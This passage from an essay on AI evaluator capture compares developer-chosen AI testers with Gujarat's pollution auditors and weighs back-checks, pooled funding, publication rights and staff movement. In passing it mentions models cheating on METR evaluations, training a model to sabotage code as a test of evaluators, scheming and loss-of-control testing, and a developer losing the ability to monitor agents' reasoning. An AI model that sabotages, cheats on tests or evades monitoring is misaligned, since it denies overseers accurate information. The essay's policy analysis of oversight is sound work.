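Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without back-checks would leave room for bribes, and back-checks alone would do little if auditors still needed to please the next client.

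### How far the comparison goes

Most AI evaluators resemble the auditors under Gujarat's old rules in that the developer decides whom to let in. Those audits were too cheap to cover all the measurements. An evaluator who accepts four days for a four-week job can't do all the measurements either, though SecureBio at least disclosed how little time it had.

The Gujarat comparison is weaker on measurement. The auditors and back-checkers there measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same technology, so a large gap between their readings was suspicious. But two honest evaluators can reach very different results on the same AI model. METR alone got very different results for one model when it counted cheating in three ways.

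Another way to check AI evaluators is to plant a fault in a model they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues point to forensic laboratories, where testers can slip simulated cases into an examiner's routine work. For AI, a neutral body could train a model to sabotage code in rare circumstances and see which evaluators report it. An evaluator that failed to report the sabotage might be captured or merely incompetent, but the public would want to know in either case.

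Random assignment is also harder for AI evaluations than it was in Gujarat, which had 34 to 42 audit firms doing fairly standard work. Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for loss of control, and assigning a biology team to look for scheming would make the evaluation more independent but much worse.

Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their utilities disconnected at least once. AISI can't cut off a developer's electricity, so honest reports alone might not make developers behave better.

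A fast takeoff would weaken back-checks further, because they deter people mainly through repetition. If somebody checks 20% of reports at random, an evaluator that slants ten reports has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked, compared with 20% for an evaluator that slants only one. A six-week takeoff leaves time for one full evaluation, so the threat of a later check would deter little unless the penalty for a slanted report were very large.

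### Keeping access, and keeping sources

An evaluator that refuses fees still wants access to the developer's next model. Without it, the evaluator has nothing to test, and the evaluator's staff can understand this without the developer ever making a threat. Adan and colleagues cite the researcher Meredith Whittaker's account of "structural capture", in which people who depend on industry's infrastructure feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access.

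Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African evaluation projects. They found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computers, data, funding or model access they needed never had more than partial independence. This follows partly from how they define independence, which includes being able to run adversarial tests without risking the infrastructure. The finding is about what evaluators were free to do, and doesn't show that any of them softened a result.

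METR's case suggests that a well-known evaluator can criticise a developer and still get deeper access later. A smaller evaluator may have less protection, because far fewer people would notice if Anthropic stopped inviting a little-known team of biologists than if it excluded METR.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really dismissed for warning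 that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

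OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said in a statement quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with their letter, which urged the company to keep working with outside researchers.

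OpenAI gave no specifics, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but he attributes this to OpenAI's track record, which is weak evidence about three particular dismissals.

The three researchers feared that their former colleagues would now be afraid to speak. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Suppose ten engineers know about a problem and each independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If fear halves each engineer's chance to 10%, the evaluator's chance drops to 65%. If only three engineers know, the same change lowers it from 49% to 27%. An honest evaluator could therefore publish a more favourable report because nobody mentioned the problem.

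Balesni and Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, possibly to protect its relationship with OpenAI, but most organisations would decline to discuss another employer's personnel dispute.

### People who move between evaluators and developers

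An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it, and developers pay so much more than AISI that such a job is very attractive. A former employee may also own the developer's shares or have close friends there. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found a small pool of qualified evaluators, overlapping heavily with developers' own staff. It also describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and a risk of intellectual monoculture. This evidence shows that there is an opportunity for capture, but not how often it happens.

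The Gujarat experiment gives some reason for hope. Auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed, although earlier work by psychologists, discussed by Duflo and colleagues, had held that auditors couldn't stay impartial once they were deeply involved in a client's interests. But the auditors in Gujarat spent only about a day at each plant three times a year. An embedded evaluator who eats lunch with the same engineers for four months may find it harder to write that their work is unsafe.

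A complete ban on movement between developers and evaluators would exclude many of the people who understand frontier training, because they learned about it at a frontier developer. If a testing team of 20 included two people from each of four developers, a ban on former employees would remove eight people, or 40% of its staff. A rule against testing a former employer would exclude only two people from any one evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues also support barring people from an evaluation if they or their immediate family own shares in the company. These rules don't address shared outlook, which the team could reduce by hiring some people from outside the AI industry.

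### Who writes the standards

A developer that chooses what an evaluation measures can shape its outcome without influencing the evaluator's answer. Adan and colleagues distinguish the authority to supply tasks from the authority to set a framework, which includes deciding what counts as harm and how to score it. An evaluator may be free to write every task but still have to judge the results against a threshold the developer chose.

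According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic's draft bill would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The catastrophe would have to be able to kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, so a danger that could kill 40 people and cause $900 million in damage wouldn't qualify. The word "imminent" may matter even more in a fast takeoff, because evaluators might not be able to show that a danger was imminent until it was too late to prevent it.

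Kalkar and colleagues think this focus on catastrophe serves developers, because it draws attention away from common harms such as unfair decisions about job applicants. Some of them work for evaluation organisations that might get more work under a broader approach, though that doesn't make them wrong. The focus they describe is better evidence of a shared outlook than of capture, since critics who want to halt frontier development worry about catastrophe even more than the developers do. Catastrophic risks are also a sensible priority in preparing for a takeoff.

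Developers' influence is harder to defend when it extends to the details of scoring. Esposito and Zhang recommend that important tests be governed independently, with public procedures and secret questions. Secrecy keeps developers from training on the questions, and public procedures let outsiders see whether somebody has made the test easier.

### Control over publication

Even an honest evaluator can mislead the public if the developer decides which findings to release. In the earlier example, 200 of every 1,000 models were dangerous, and a good test caught 140 of them. If developers quietly suppress half of those warnings, the public hears no warning about 930 models, of which 130 are dangerous (60 that the test missed and 70 that the developers hid). Such a model has a 14% chance of being dangerous, but people would assume 7%. Suppressing half the warnings has the same effect as cutting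 the test's catch rate from 70% to 35%.

Giving evaluators the right to announce that a developer withheld something repairs much of this damage, because a clean report without such a notice again leaves a 7% chance of danger. Developers might respond by withholding information routinely, so that the notices no longer stood out. If they did so for a random half of all models, a report with a notice and no published warning would leave a 20% chance of danger, the same as before the test, so it should not reassure readers.

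Developers would have a reason to withhold less information if officials refused to rely on incomplete reports. Kalkar and colleagues similarly propose making "insufficient evidence" a valid result, so that a company can't improve its result by hiding information. METR and Apollo's agreements already give them some rights to explain redactions, but no law obliges anyone to treat a redacted report as inconclusive.

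### Paying evaluators without choosing them

Kalkar and colleagues would apply much of the Gujarat design to AI through a compulsory pooled fund. Developers would pay fees into it, and a separately governed administrator would choose the evaluator and pay for the work. Another body would decide which evaluators qualify. Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

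| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | The developer | The developer and Accenture | Accenture has other business with the developer |
| METR at Anthropic | The developer, by agreement with METR | METR's donors | The developer can decline to renew |
| AISI | The government, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | Political pressure, as well as dependence on access |
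| A pooled fund | An independent administrator | Developers, through compulsory fees | It needs a law and enough qualified evaluators |

Some precedents are less reassuring than they appear. American companies must pay for the board that oversees their financial auditors, but they still hire the auditors themselves. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on its platforms, but the board relies on Meta to top up the trust. American drug regulation is a closer match. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund the FDA's reviews, and the FDA decides whether a product is safe enough to sell.

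Protecting evaluators' independence also takes time. Under the plan by Kalkar and colleagues, an arbitrator would settle disputes about access, and a panel would hear disputes about findings. If each process took two weeks, the two would use up four weeks of a six-week takeoff. The administrator could avoid some of this delay by assigning evaluators and settling their access a year in advance, and by letting them report urgent dangers before disputes are resolved.

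### When capture makes the option worthless, or worse

If capture only silences warnings, it lowers the value of evaluation capacity. In the worked model, building early had an advantage of 2 units, assuming reliable access, a response to every warning, and an average harm of 1.8 units from misleading tests. Warnings in a fast takeoff contributed 4 units to that result. If k is the chance that developers capture the evaluator, the advantage falls to 2 − 4k, which is positive when k is below 50%.

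The limit is much lower if people believe a captured evaluator's clean results. If its reassurance does another 4 units of harm on average, the advantage becomes 2 − 8k, and building early is no longer worthwhile once k exceeds 25%. Public distrust would reduce this harm, but people who distrust every evaluator would also ignore the honest ones.

A weak evaluator can also do damage by making a stronger one less likely. Suppose a weak evaluator is worth 1 unit and a strong one, with legal powers and independent funding, is worth 10. If there is a 30% chance that legislators will create the strong one when no weak one exists, starting with nothing is worth 3 units on average. If the weak evaluator reduces that chance to 25%, having it is worth 3.25 units, slightly more than starting with nothing. If it reduces the chance to 15%, having it is worth 2.35 units, and the public would be better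 off without it. The break-even point is about 22%.

The history of auditing suggests that weak arrangements can last a long time. In Gujarat, plants were still choosing and paying their own auditors 13 years after the audit scheme began, although the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the scheme produced unreliable information. In the United States, three former heads of the financial regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 reform left this out. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

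AI legislation has moved faster so far. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to have yearly audits by financially independent auditors. California passed a law in September that lets evaluators earn an official designation but doesn't require developers to use them. Legislators wrote both laws while voluntary testing was expanding, so voluntary evaluators evidently haven't prevented stronger rules entirely. But the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, and if a fast takeoff came in 2027, the public would have to rely mostly on evaluators that developers had agreed to admit.
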